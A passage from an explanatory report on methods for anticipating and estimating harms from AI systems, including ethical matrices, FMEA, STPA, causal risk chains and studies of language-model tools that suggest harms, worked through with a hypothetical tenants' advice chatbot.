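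| Small landlords | Lose rent that a tenant wrongly withholds | Face accusations about repairs they have already made | Have no say over what the charity stores about them |

Filling in every cell brings up harms that none of the four statements mentions, such as a tenant signing an accusation in a language they cannot read. Some of the entries are surely weak. A cell also leaves out the steps between the chatbot's behaviour and the harm. Engineers trace those steps with failure analysis.

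Consulting real stakeholders would improve this matrix. An adviser might know that landlords in the city rarely retaliate over repairs but often do over complaints to the council. The team could then replace the first risk with the second.

### Rating two of the cells

Microsoft's guidance rates each type of harm on severity, scale, probability and frequency. To apply these factors to two cells of the matrix, suppose the chatbot has 20,000 conversations a year, 2,000 of them about eviction notices, and in a trial it gets the deadline wrong for 3% of the notices. At that rate, it would give 60 tenants a year the wrong deadline. If a quarter of them rely on the answer without checking it, 15 would miss their chance to contest the eviction.

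| Factor | What it measures | Wrong law, tenants facing eviction | Saved chats, tenants with a violent partner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severity | How acutely the technology could affect someone's wellbeing | High: loss of a home | High: injury or death |
| Scale | How broadly the effect could spread across groups | Moderate: one conversation in ten is about eviction | Low: probably few users |
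| Probability | How likely the effect is | Low for each tenant: 15 in 2,000 | Unknown, perhaps low |
| Frequency | How often an individual or group would feel it | Moderate: more than once a month among all tenants | Low: perhaps once in several years |
| Overall | The team's judgement | High | High |

The frequency row is ambiguous because Microsoft asks how often "an individual or group" would experience the effect, and the answer can differ between the two. One tenant loses a home to a wrong deadline at most once, while tenants as a group lose homes that way every month. A team has to choose one meaning and use it consistently.

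The guidance also gives no rule for combining the four factors. In a sample assessment, Microsoft rates emotional distress, privacy loss and manipulation as high and physical damage as low, and describes the assessment as qualitative and meant for setting priorities. If the charity's team averaged its ratings, the cell on violent partners would be rated low. That would be a bad decision, because someone could die and the software firm can probably fix the problem in a day by not saving chats.

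MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* describes how ORCAA uses colours instead. Its auditors consider how likely a harm is, how many people it would affect and how badly, along with any legal limits. They shade a cell green if it raises no ethical worries, yellow if it raises some, and red if a stakeholder could suffer grave harm or the system breaks a hard constraint, so both of the charity's cells would be red.

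A rating is useful only if it leads to action. The California State Assembly's slides on auditing, *Algorithm Audits* (2025), end the matrix exercise with statistical tests and remedies for the main risks. The charity could test the chatbot on several hundred real notices before launch, and have it refer every deadline question to an adviser until it passes.

### What the model's maker could have foreseen

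The AI company could have foreseen the system error in general terms. It knows that its model sometimes states the law wrongly and that the training data stops at a certain date, and it can measure the model's accuracy on legal questions in several languages. It could also have foreseen the misuse, because a tester can ask the model for a letter full of false legal threats and see whether it complies without knowing about this charity.

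Only the builder was in a position to foresee the harm from saved chats, because the builder decided to save them. The model may work the same way whether or not the chat window keeps a history. The builder is also better placed to foresee retaliation over repairs, because the charity's advisers may see such cases every week. Someone at the AI company might think of it, but would have to pick out repair letters from thousands of other uses and know how insecure local leases are.

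Even when the maker can foresee a behaviour, the builder often has to identify the harm it would cause. Suppose the city recently cut the time for contesting an eviction from 30 days to 14. The maker can predict that its model will sometimes give outdated law, but someone who knows the city has to recognise that this outdated answer will cause people to lose their homes. The builder, in turn, may not know how well the model handles Somali unless the maker publishes test results or the charity pays for its own tests.

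The builder also knows what the chatbot will replace. In May 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, took down a chatbot called Tessa after it gave users harmful diet advice. The association had meant Tessa to replace a helpline that nearly 70,000 people used in 2022. ORCAA's auditors later sketched a matrix for Tessa that gave visitors with eating disorders their own row, since bad advice could trigger a relapse. They believe such an audit could have prevented the failure. That seems plausible, but they drew up the sketch as a thought experiment after the failure was known.

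The same decision would change the ratings for the tenants' chatbot. If the charity closed its phone line, the share of tenants who rely on a wrong deadline might rise from a quarter to three quarters. The number who miss their chance to contest an eviction would then rise from 15 to 45 a year, even if the model stayed the same.

In *Dealing with High Impact AI*, a statement prepared for a US Senate forum, O'Neil (2023) makes choosing a specific use case the first step and concludes that no universal checklist can cover the safety of all AI systems. ORCAA advises auditing language models one use at a time, starting where the stakes are highest. A charity with one chatbot can do this, but the maker of a general-purpose model can do it for perhaps a few dozen of the model's uses.

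### How people get on with these exercises

The best direct evidence on how such exercises suit general-purpose systems comes from a university class. For *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) gave 38 students an 80-minute role-playing task. In teams of three or four, students played a machine-learning scientist, a product manager and a representative of users, and filled in an impact assessment template from the US government's CIO Council, the Canadian Treasury Board or Microsoft. The Microsoft template was its Responsible AI Impact Assessment, not Harms Modeling. Half the teams assessed a video chatbot for any use, and the others assessed the same technology as a tool for interviewing job applicants.

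Students named the value they thought most urgent for their product before and after the task, and half changed their answer. Their average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32, where 5 meant "very concerned". Several began to worry about people who would never use the product, such as workers who might lose their jobs. More students also suggested ways to prevent harm afterward.

The templates influenced which harms the students noticed. Five students who used Microsoft's template added stereotyping to their main concerns, and nobody with another template did. Several who used the American template, the only one with a question about under-18s, added effects on children. It is encouraging that prompts can draw attention to a harm, but as with the published taxonomies, a harm that no prompt mentions may be overlooked.

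Students who assessed the general-purpose chatbot complained that parts of the templates did not fit. One wrote that the questionnaire seemed to be for someone "both creating a model and applying it to a given application domain". Another pointed out that the issues would differ by industry. Some teams made up a use to answer the questions. Those that refused found that some multiple-choice questions allowed only one answer when several applied.

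Johnson and Heidari treat their numbers as suggestive and ran no significance tests. Every team filled in a template, so some of the change may have come from discussing the product for an hour, not from the template. The students had also chosen a course on AI ethics, so they were probably more willing than the average employee.

Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, observed much less willing people. They spent about 22 hours in meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation that already had templates and training for responsible AI (RAI), and a team to promote them. Most data scientists ignored these resources. One skipped the sections on fairness and validation in a design template, and another replied at once that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project". One team filled in its assessment templates after finishing the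 work, only to show clients that it had complied.

Nahar and colleagues concluded that the staff needed motivation more than better forms. They tried to motivate participants with short, alarming stories, written by a language model, about harms that each participant's own system might cause. In one example, a system that schedules lift repairs neglects the accessibility lift because only one employee uses it, and the lift traps him for hours. In a test with 29 practitioners, those who saw such stories spent ten times as long identifying harms as those who saw ordinary stories, and found five times as many new categories of harm. Nahar and colleagues suspect that earlier tools in which language models suggest harms, such as AHA! and Farsight, work better for people who already care.

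These effects are large, but they concern effort and variety rather than accuracy. The system deliberately picks the most severe stories, which might lead a team to overrate dramatic harms and neglect dull, common ones. A story about a man stuck in a lift is a good reason to think about disabled users, but it doesn't help a team estimate how often lifts get stuck.

### Is it just form-filling?

Critics fear that templates will be filled in as a formality, and the team that completed its templates for clients is a clear example. An employee can write "a user could experience distress" in every cell of a matrix in ten minutes and learn nothing. The completed form may do harm if it convinces managers that someone has dealt with the problem. One student in the classroom study noticed that the Canadian template had a question about whether a procedure for handling a problem existed, but none about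 what the procedure had to contain.

Defenders reply that this is a misuse of the tools. The Food Ethics Council's *Ethical Matrix* (2019) calls the matrix an aid to rational thought and democratic deliberation, "not a substitute for them". On this view, the value lies in the conversation, which the table just records. Worth, Panagiotidou and Simperl provide some evidence for this in *Brokering Ethics*. They interviewed 22 users of the Data Ethics Canvas, a one-page set of questions from the Open Data Institute. They argue that the canvas can help people who see data differently reach an understanding, though it gives little guidance and leaves a lot to whoever runs the session. Most of the interviewees were enthusiasts, and seven worked for the institute.

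A written harms assessment can also help an employee show that the company knew about a danger. Data & Society's *Pilot 3 Case Report* (2025) quotes a team that was building a chatbot for a spiritual wellness company backed by private equity. Managers seeking a quick return had dismissed the team's proposals for safeguards. The team then brought in outside researchers and described their written assessment as "empowering as leverage in internal discussions".

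The critics are right about exercises that unwilling staff complete alone, late and for somebody else's benefit, and a compulsory template is likely to produce many of these. The defence is convincing only where the people filling in the matrix can still change the product. ORCAA therefore recommends drafting the matrix while the system is being designed and revising it as new concerns emerge. The charity would have to revise its matrix when housing law changes and when the AI company replaces the model behind the chatbot.

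## How is the path from model behaviour to harm modelled?

A matrix entry such as "miss a deadline and lose the home" combines several steps. A tenant loses the home because of a chatbot's mistake only if the tenant believes the answer, nobody corrects it, the real deadline passes, and the court refuses extra time.

Safety engineers have traced steps like these in aircraft and power stations for decades. They have used the same techniques comparatively little on general-purpose AI, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*.

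### Looking for parts that fail

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which dates from the 1940s, analysts break a product or process into steps and list the ways each step can go wrong. For each failure, they write down the effect, the cause and any check that might catch it. They then score its severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, multiply the three scores to get a "risk priority number", and address the failures with the highest numbers first.

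Here are three failures of the tenants' chatbot, with invented scores:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Priority number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives an outdated deadline | 8 | 4 | 9 | 288 |
| Uses legal terms the tenant does not understand | 3 | 8 | 5 | 120 |
| Shows saved chats to a violent partner | 10 | 1 | 9 | 90 |

The outdated deadline ranks first largely because it is hard to detect, which seems right, since a wrong date looks just like a correct one. But legal jargon ranks above a possible killing, so multiplying scores can mislead a team just as averaging them can. The scores are only ranks, so a severity of 10 is not necessarily about three times as bad as a severity of 3.

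The list of failures is probably more useful than the ranking. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) tried FMEA on text-to-image models. They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who develop or evaluate such models. They then identified 22 possible failures in preparing the training data, 14 in combining the model with filters in a public demo, and 11 in a film-maker's use of the demo to draw storyboards.

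Many of the failures, such as filters that let sexual images through, were already well known, but others were new to the researchers. For example, a filter meant to remove foreign-language text might also remove recently coined English words. Marginalised groups often coin such words, so artists from those groups might find that the model can't interpret their vocabulary. A general list of harms would be unlikely to suggest such a small, specific harm.

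### When every part works

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, argued in the early 2000s that safety is a property of a whole system, because sound parts can interact in harmful ways. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) builds on that idea. Analysts first name the losses that stakeholders could suffer and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and what feedback each controller gets. For every control action, they ask whether harm could follow if the controller omits it, takes it wrongly, takes it too early or too late, continues it for too long, or stops it too soon. Finally, they look for reasons that might happen.

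The charity's lawyer updates the leaflets for the tenants' chatbot, the software firm loads them, the chatbot advises a tenant, and the tenant writes to the landlord or the court. Suppose a legal deadline changes on 1 March, but the lawyer's update doesn't reach the software firm until 15 March. For two weeks, the chatbot gives tenants the old deadline. Nothing has malfunctioned, so an FMEA of the model would probably miss the problem. STPA would include it under a standard category, control actions that come too late. The STPA diagram would also show where feedback is missing. A tenant who loses a home after bad advice has little reason to come back and tell the chatbot, so the charity may never find out.

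In their text-to-image study, Rismani and colleagues found 22, 16 and 9 unsafe control actions at the three stages. Some matched the FMEA results, but others concerned relations between teams. For example, the team responsible for ethical requirements might deliver them too late for the product team to build the filters, a problem that testing the model itself would not uncover.

The lead researcher spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis, a manageable amount of time for most companies. The quality of the results is harder to judge because the researchers checked them against published work, which can confirm known harms but not new ones. The same person led both kinds of analysis, so the study is a poor basis for deciding which method finds more harms.

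In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) introduced FMEA and STPA to 30 people who manage the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. These practitioners liked the structure but doubted that the methods would work for a system with no defined application, such as a large language model. One research scientist said it would be hard to list the functions of a large model "because the boundaries are not there anymore". The objection is a good one, although these were first impressions after about five minutes' introduction to each method.

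Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, ran into the same problem when they applied STPA to a sepsis warning system for premature babies, an automatic insulin system for people with diabetes, and a text-to-image platform. For the text-to-image platform, a boundary around "use of the demo" was too vague to show whether anyone could control a given hazard, so they narrowed it to making and sharing one product, such as a storyboard for a video. The analysis then worked, but only because they had given a general-purpose system a specific use. An analyst could do the same for other uses, but analysing a thousand of them at 11 hours each would take one person about six years.

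The model would also change in that time. Rismani and colleagues found a class of harms that ordinary STPA does not usually consider, in which retraining, updates or wider use outpace the safeguards. The role of an AI system can also change even if the model doesn't. A sepsis warning is advice if doctors may ignore it, but it in effect controls them if the hospital requires them to follow it. Rismani and colleagues adapted STPA to allow for both kinds of change.

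### Chains that nobody sees whole

The charity, its lawyer and the software firm could draw their diagram together in an afternoon. Drawing one is much harder when several companies run different parts of a system and each sees only its own part.

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives the example of an employer's mental-health chatbot. An employee types "I'm feeling overwhelmed", and a database adds the employee's recent messages about project deadlines and late-night work. Another company's software classifies this as a mental-health crisis, which brings in a crisis plan, and a language model writes a therapeutic reply to match. The employee's moment of stress is now handled as a high-priority case with a formal report.

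Each part might pass its own test. The database found relevant messages, the crisis detector may have an acceptable rate of false alarms, and the reply would suit a real crisis. Neumann and Singh use the term "cascade" for the way such effects build up, and they want auditors to examine cascades as well as models. They also apply the idea to the companies involved, since each controls some of the parts and none can observe them all. The employee may therefore never learn whose mistake led to the report.

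The paper uses the example as an illustration and does not measure how often cascades occur. An engineer trained in STPA would find much of it familiar. Neumann and Singh add that, in practice, nobody has the information to draw the whole diagram. AI agents that choose their own tools make this worse, because the chain forms only after the user makes a request.

### Who meets the technology, and how

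In *Not My Voice!*, Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang (2024) model a pathway to harm as a connection between the people responsible and the people harmed. They studied 35 incidents from 2019 to 2023 involving speech generators, programs that produce artificial speech and can often copy a particular person's voice. They group those harmed according to their exposure to the technology: people may be its subject, interact with it, suffer from its use without being in either group, or be excluded from using it. They group those responsible by whether they created or deployed the system and whether they meant harm.

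One example is "swatting", in which a hoaxer makes a false emergency call to send armed police to somebody's home. The hoaxer uses an artificial voice and intends harm. The police officers interact with the voice and are deceived by it, but they are partly responsible for what they do next. The people in the house never hear the voice, but they may suffer injury, damage to their property or severe distress. Other citizens may have to wait longer for the police.

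Voice actors are harmed through a different pathway. Companies used their recordings to create artificial voices, in some cases under contracts from 2005 or 2016, long before anyone could have understood what they were agreeing to. The actors are the subjects of the technology and lose income because of it, while the companies seek profit without necessarily wishing them harm. Both cases involve artificial speech, but they need different remedies, such as fairer contracts for the actors and better checks on emergency calls to stop the hoaxers.

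This approach works best for harms that have already happened. But one of the five pathways that Hutiri and colleagues describe, consumer fraud, is based on two incidents in which journalists cloned their own voices to show that banks' and tax offices' voice checks were vulnerable, and no customer lost money in either. The pathways also don't show how common each harm is. Still, Ziosi and colleagues report that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations don't systematically list misuse scenarios, so a collection of known pathways would give many of them a better starting point than they have now.

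### Asking too much of a model

Harm often arises simply because someone has given a model a job it cannot do well enough. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) compares the performance a task needs with the performance a model can realistically deliver. Automatic transcription with a few errors is fine for voicemail, because people can usually guess what the caller meant, but not for a court case, where the exact words matter.

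The method draws on 774 cases: 261 in which AI had done harm, 64 widely used applications and 449 industry case studies. It uses seven three-by-three grids developed from these cases. The three main grids compare expected with required performance, expected gaps between groups with the importance of avoiding them, and expected performance with the severity of errors. The other four help a team fill these in by considering the quality of the data, important facts missing from the data, how far users expect and tolerate errors, and how easily someone can spot and correct them.

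A team could use the grids before writing any code. For example, a model that is right 97% of the time is probably accurate enough to explain the general meaning of a landlord's letter, since the tenant has the letter and can notice mistakes, but it is not accurate enough for eviction deadlines.

Saxena and colleagues deliberately left out malicious misuse, so the method would not help with swatting. It also doesn't cover harm from a model that performs well, as when an accurate repair letter provokes a landlord into ending a tenancy. So far, the evidence for the method comes from six case studies by the team that designed it. The maker of a general-purpose model could only fill in one side of each main grid, because the required performance depends on the task.

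### From a story to an estimate

None of these methods estimates how many people a system will hurt. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a risk model needs both a causal scenario and an estimate of its likelihood and severity. The scenario should name the trigger, the conditions that must already hold, the events that follow in causal order, the points where a safeguard could work or fail, and the final harm. They complain that most published work on AI deals with scenarios and estimates separately. Many attempts to estimate risk stop at a model's score on a capability test, which Touzet and colleagues regard as an input to a risk model, not its result.

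Engineers have two standard ways to build such a scenario. In a fault tree, they start from the harm and work backwards to its causes. The tenant loses the right to contest an eviction only if the answer is wrong *and* nobody checks it *and* the court allows no extra time. In an event tree, they start from the wrong answer and follow each branch forwards. A landmark American study of nuclear reactors combined the two in 1975. Its approach gained influence after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where equipment failures and human errors interacted in ways that older methods had struggled to predict. Nuclear engineers can take many of their probabilities from component tests and operating records, but few such records exist for AI.

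Suppose a national charity runs a larger version of the tenants' chatbot. All the numbers here are invented.

| Step | Rate | Number per month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chats with tenants | | 200,000 |
| The chat concerns eviction | 2% | 4,000 |
| The chatbot gives a wrong deadline | 5% | 200 |
| Nobody checks the answer | 30% | 60 |
| The tenant loses a legal right | 10% | 6 |

The estimate of six cases a month is imprecise. The charity can count its chats about eviction fairly well, but suppose that each of the last three rates could be three times higher or lower than the team thinks. The total could then be anywhere from about 0.2 cases a month (6 ÷ 27), if all three rates are at their lowest, to 162 (6 × 27), if all three are at their highest.

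The three rates are unlikely to all be that far off in the same direction. Engineers allow for this with Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each rate within its range, multiplies the values, and repeats thousands of times. If every ratio of error up to threefold is equally likely and the errors are independent, 90% of the results fall between about 1 and 37 cases. The average is about 11, nearly twice the original estimate, because high errors add more cases than low errors remove.

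The rates may also depend on each other. Suppose the team measures each one separately, across all tenants who ask about eviction, and gets the same averages as before. Behind those averages there could be two very different groups:

| Tenants | Eviction chats | Wrong deadline | Nobody checks | Right lost | Cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read little English | 400 | 23% | 75% | 28% | 19.3 |
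| All others | 3,600 | 3% | 25% | 8% | 2.2 |
| Average or total | 4,000 | 5% | 30% | 10% | 21.5 |

The true total is about 21, more than three times what the team gets by multiplying the averages, because the tenants who receive the most wrong answers are also the least able to check them or undo the damage. Touzet and colleagues warn that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies. They recommend tools such as Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it.

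### Do the numbers help?

Critics of such estimates have a strong case. Touzet and colleagues, who favour quantification, warn of "quantitative bias", people's tendency to give numbers too much weight even when their accuracy is doubtful. Where data are missing, experts have to estimate the rates, and they may overrate failures that were recently in the news. One practitioner interviewed by Rismani and colleagues said it was often impossible to tell whether a risk was 10% or 90% likely. The US Navy's safety programme for submarines does not accept probability estimates as grounds for certification, because nobody can verify them.

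This criticism would be fair if a report gave only the figure of six cases, but the charity can learn a lot from the chain even without trusting the total. If its lawyer reads 400 answers about eviction and finds 20 wrong deadlines, the true error rate is probably between 3% and 7%, and the full range shrinks from 0.2–162 to about 0.4–76. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about what tenants and courts do, which phoning a hundred tenants might reduce but more tests of the model would not.

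The chain also helps to compare safeguards. If a prompt to ring an adviser cuts the share of unchecked answers from 30% to 10%, it prevents two-thirds of the cases, whether the estimate is 0.2 cases or 162. Halving the chatbot's error rate would prevent only half. It would prevent none if tenants trusted the better chatbot so much that the share of unchecked answers doubled.

The numbers are much less useful for deciding whether a system is safe enough. Touzet and colleagues propose that developers estimate the harm and regulators compare the estimate with a limit set in advance. If the limit were 20 cases a month, an estimate ranging from 0.2 to 162 would not show whether the system met it, and a developer keen to release the chatbot could get under the limit by choosing slightly lower but defensible rates. Independent experts would have to audit the inputs, as the paper suggests, but for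 many social harms they would have little data to check them against.

### Harms without a countable event

The eviction chain ends in a countable event, because a tenant either loses a right or doesn't. But when a widower talks to a chatbot every evening, no single conversation can be identified as the one that harmed him. To model his case as a chain, an analyst would need the probability that a single chat makes someone dependent, and it is doubtful that such a number means anything. The analyst would also need to know whether he would have lost touch with his friends anyway. The practitioners Rismani and colleagues interviewed said that their quantitative tests could not capture diffuse, long-term effects of this kind.

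Slow harms can also change the rates in the chain. If hundreds of thousands of tenants use chatbots to contest evictions, the courts may become overloaded and grant fewer extensions. More of the tenants who miss a deadline would then lose their rights, and the 10% in the last step would rise even if the chatbot made no more mistakes. A chain with fixed rates leaves this out. An STPA diagram can include this feedback from the courts to the tenants, but it would not show how many more tenants would lose their homes.

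## Do language models help people foresee more harms?

Someone has to think of a harm before anyone can trace what leads to it or estimate how often it happens. Language models can suggest harms in seconds, and several research groups have built tools that use them for this. The suggestions are easy to count, but it is much harder to find out whether they are the ones a team needed.

### Filling in the matrix automatically

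Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *AHA!*, automated most of the work of filling in an ethical matrix. Their tool, whose name stands for "Anticipating Harms of AI", works in five steps:

1. The user describes how an organisation will use an AI system, such as a program that decides which job applicants are qualified.
2. GPT-3 lists the stakeholders, including indirect ones such as an applicant's family. These become the rows of the matrix.
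3. The user chooses the bad behaviours to consider, which become the columns. The program might reject a qualified applicant or accept an unqualified one, and might do so once or repeatedly.
4. For each cell, the tool writes a vignette, a short fictional situation that asks the reader to imagine being that stakeholder when the system behaves that way. It breaks off at "you may be harmed because".
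5. GPT-3 and crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, complete the sentence. The user then reviews the results.

Buçinca and colleagues tried this on five scenarios: hiring, loan applications, disease diagnosis, moderation of social media posts, and a program that checks employees' emails for toxic language. They collected 4,113 completions and judged 288 of them (7%) not meaningful, mostly because the text made no sense. Crowd workers had written nearly two-thirds of these, even though the researchers had already rejected and replaced about 40% of the crowd's answers. However, a completion only had to make sense and describe a harm to count as meaningful, and nobody rated how likely or serious the harms were.

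The completions included more demeaning treatment of groups when the email program missed toxic language, and more lost jobs and opportunities when it wrongly accused someone. Whether an error happened once or repeatedly made no significant difference to the kinds of harm. This may be because the vignettes hardly distinguished the two, with one version mentioning "a post" and the other "posts". A team worried about slow, cumulative harms would have to describe the repetition much more clearly.

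In the email scenario, crowd workers found an average of 13.7 kinds of harm per stakeholder, GPT-3 found 14.1, and the two together found 19.2. These averages imply that about 8.6 kinds overlapped and that each source added about five the other missed. The two together also found more kinds than either alone in the other four scenarios. However, the combined list drew on six completions per vignette and each separate list on three, so the combined list could not have been shorter than either one. Six completions from GPT-3 alone might have done as well, but the researchers did not test this. There is some better evidence that people and the model complement each other, because they produced significantly different mixes of harms in four of the five scenarios, with the crowd writing more about legal trouble and damaged reputations.

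Nine professionals with experience of responsible AI, seven of them from one large technology company, reviewed the results. All nine found plausible harms they thought they would have missed. One, for example, had not considered the stress on content moderators. They disagreed about when a team should use the tool. Some wanted it as a starting point for teams with no training, while others wanted people to think for themselves first and then use it as a check.

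Several also worried that although the tool helps people think of harms, it leaves them with a long list to review. Each scenario produced about 820 completions, so a reviewer who spent one minute on each would need nearly 14 hours. One professional wanted the tool to indicate severity, and another asked whose values such scores would reflect. A third thought a long list might persuade executives to pay for more legal staff, and imagined telling them "we've got 700 issues on the legal consequences". That might work, but the executives would be responding to the length of the list, regardless of what was on it.

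All five scenarios involved binary classifiers, which give a yes-or-no answer and can be wrong in two ways, so the main columns are easy to choose. A chat model that drafts a letter has no equivalent pair of errors. The method also needs the system's use to be specified. In early trials, when a vignette did not say what would follow from the system's answer, both GPT-3 and the crowd described bad ways to use the system instead of the harms that resulted. A team assessing a general-purpose model needs to find both the bad uses and the resulting harms.

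### Starting from the uses

*FARSIGHT* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that suggests uses as well as harms. It is for people who prototype by writing prompts for a general-purpose model, many of whom have no background in AI. While designing it, the researchers interviewed six such people at Google with no expertise in responsible AI. None of them usually thought about harm when writing a prompt.

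Farsight appears beside the prompt as the user works. It converts the prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares this with more than 3,000 news reports in the AI Incident Database. If enough reports are similar, a warning symbol lights up. Clicking it opens a sidebar with the reports and some possible uses of the prototype. A language model writes these uses and sorts them into intended uses, high-stakes uses and misuses. The user can also open a diagram that branches from the prompt to uses, from each use to stakeholders, and from each stakeholder to harms, and can edit, delete or add branches. A simpler version, Farsight Lite, leaves out the diagram.

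For a prompt that detects toxic text, the tool suggested that personnel departments might use the prompt to screen job applicants, which most participants had not expected. The tool also suggested that online moderators might use the prompt to find toxic posts, and that hate groups might use it to find recruits. One participant combined the last two ideas and realised that moderators could get death threats from hate groups who felt censored.

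To test whether people learned from Farsight, Wang and colleagues gave 42 Google employees three tasks. Participants first had ten minutes to list harms from an email summariser without help. They then had up to 25 minutes to do the same for a toxicity detector, using one of three aids: Farsight, Farsight Lite, or a document combining Microsoft's Harms Modeling guide with the taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues. Finally, they had ten minutes to list harms from an article summariser, again without help.

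On average, the 14 people who had used Farsight found 2.42 more harms in the last task than in the first, and the 14 who had used Farsight Lite found 3.00 more. Those who had used the document found 0.14 fewer. Nobody had help in the last task, so participants could not simply copy the model's suggestions. At first, most participants began with ways the software might fail. Later, more began with who might use it and for what. Farsight's users in particular paid more attention to indirect stakeholders and to harms that lead to other harms. This shift seems especially useful for a general-purpose model.

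The comparison with the document is less reliable. Wang and colleagues tested whether each group had changed, but not whether the groups' changes differed from each other. Three people did worse after using the document, perhaps because they were tired from using it, which lowered the average for their group of 14. Participants did the last task right after using the tool, so the study can't show whether the new habits would last until their next project. Farsight Lite produced a larger gain than the full version in this test, although Wang and colleagues describe the full version as more effective on every measure and link this to the greater control it gives users.

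### Could anyone tell which harms mattered?

Seven people with experience in responsible AI, four of whom co-wrote the Farsight paper, rated the 989 harms that participants listed. Three of the seven scored each harm from 1 to 4 for likelihood and severity, without knowing which aid the participant had used. The average scores did not change significantly after any of the three aids. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that Farsight's users found more harms of the same quality. That would be a good result, because the two or three extra harms would be as likely and as serious as the rest.

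The trouble is that the raters barely agreed with one another. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that would happen by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two raters each call half of the harms likely. If they chose by tossing coins, they would agree on about 50% of them. If they actually agree on 57%, kappa is (0.57 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.14. That was the average value for likelihood in the Farsight study, and for severity it was only 0.09. (The study used a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses on the four-point scale.)

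One participant wrote that if an article summary is wrong, "journalists' reputation might be harmed". Three raters scored this harm 1, 4 and 3 for likelihood, and 1, 3 and 4 for severity. With scores this inconsistent, a list of serious harms and a list of trivial ones could easily get similar averages, so the unchanged averages are weak evidence that the extra harms were as likely and severe as the others.

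Wang and colleagues suggest that people's backgrounds affect their judgements of harm, and that better raters would not solve the problem. Backgrounds surely explain some of the disagreement. Participants couldn't even agree whether an app harms students who feel left out because they don't use it. But some of the disagreement probably comes from missing details in the harm statements. The one about journalists leaves out how often the summaries are wrong, how bad the mistakes are and whether an editor checks them. One rater might imagine a misspelt name and another a false accusation of murder. If the statement described the steps from the mistake to the damaged reputation, the raters would at least be judging the same event.

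### Lists of uses and reports of past harms

In *ExploreGen*, Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 list uses of facial recognition in 46 areas of life, giving the purpose of each use, who would run the system and whom it would affect. GPT-4 also labelled each use as existing, upcoming or unlikely, and the tool discarded the unlikely ones. A second prompt then sorted the remaining uses by risk level under the EU's AI Act.

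The list included 96% of the uses the researchers had found in a literature review. It also included 16 uses they could not match to any of about three million papers, such as verifying asylum seekers' identities and catching illegal loggers. In a study with 25 practitioners, the compliance experts judged 94.5% of the risk classifications correct. More than half of the uses were high-risk or prohibited, but the developers in the study, who had not seen the classifications, considered most of the uses only slightly risky for society. A list like this could therefore alert developers to risks they underestimate.

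GPT-4 had probably been trained on much of the same literature, which makes the 96% less impressive. Discarding unlikely uses removes nonsense, but it may also remove strange uses that somebody will eventually try. Facial recognition is also a much narrower technology than a chat model.

Other researchers have started from harms that journalists have already reported. *BLIP* (Pang, Santy and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to find and summarise undesirable consequences of technology described in articles from outlets such as *WIRED* and *The Verge*. Users can browse about 5,700 summaries by technology and by the part of life affected. With BLIP, nine computer science researchers added an average of 7.00 consequences to those they had listed from memory and an online search. Six others used it to look for consequences relevant to their own projects, and all found several, in under 15 minutes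 on average.

Naturally, people can list more consequences when they have a catalogue of them. It also lets users check the evidence, because each summary links to an article about something a journalist thought worth reporting. However, the catalogue describes older products, so researchers have to work out whether the same thing could happen with a new one.

News reports can also reveal what language models tend to leave out. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2024) collected 17,590 articles that mention negative effects of AI. Most of this material was used to further train GPT-3 and Mistral-7B, a small model that anyone can download. These two models, GPT-4, and a version of Mistral-7B built to follow instructions then each wrote one harm for each of 514 descriptions of AI systems.

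About 25% of the harms GPT-4 described were economic, such as lost jobs, compared with 10% in the news sample. Fewer than 1% concerned the governance of AI, compared with 7% in the news. GPT-4 described no harms in the categories for AI-generated content and the safety of autonomous systems such as driverless cars, while GPT-3 and Mistral-7B, which were trained on news, covered every category. But these two models were less reliable. About 15% of GPT-3's answers and 9% of Mistral-7B's did not describe a negative effect, whereas all of GPT-4's did.

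These gaps may be less serious than they look, because the two categories GPT-4 missed made up only about 16 of the 514 news cases. Each model could also name only one harm per description, so GPT-4 might have named the others if asked for a longer list. The news is an imperfect standard too, since editors choose what to cover. The plausibility test was even less demanding. No harm from any of the four models counted as implausible, and the misuse of brain implants for mind control was rated "somewhat plausible".

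### Teams with an AI assistant

Teams usually assess harms together, but the tools described so far were tested on individuals. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) reported ten workshops with 54 people. Six teams discussed a chatbot companion that offers emotional support, and four discussed a system that helps allocate kidneys for transplant. Half the teams had an assistant based on GPT-4.1 that could offer hints, suggest ideas, group similar ideas and find related incidents.

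The teams used different brainstorming methods. In the Futures Wheel, participants put a development in the middle of a page and add rings of consequences around it. In empathy mapping, they choose a stakeholder and write down what that person sees, hears, thinks and feels. Two of the chatbot teams started with a blank page. For each product, each method had one team with the assistant and one without. Five raters, from a pool of 90 people who worked in law or AI engineering, then scored every idea.

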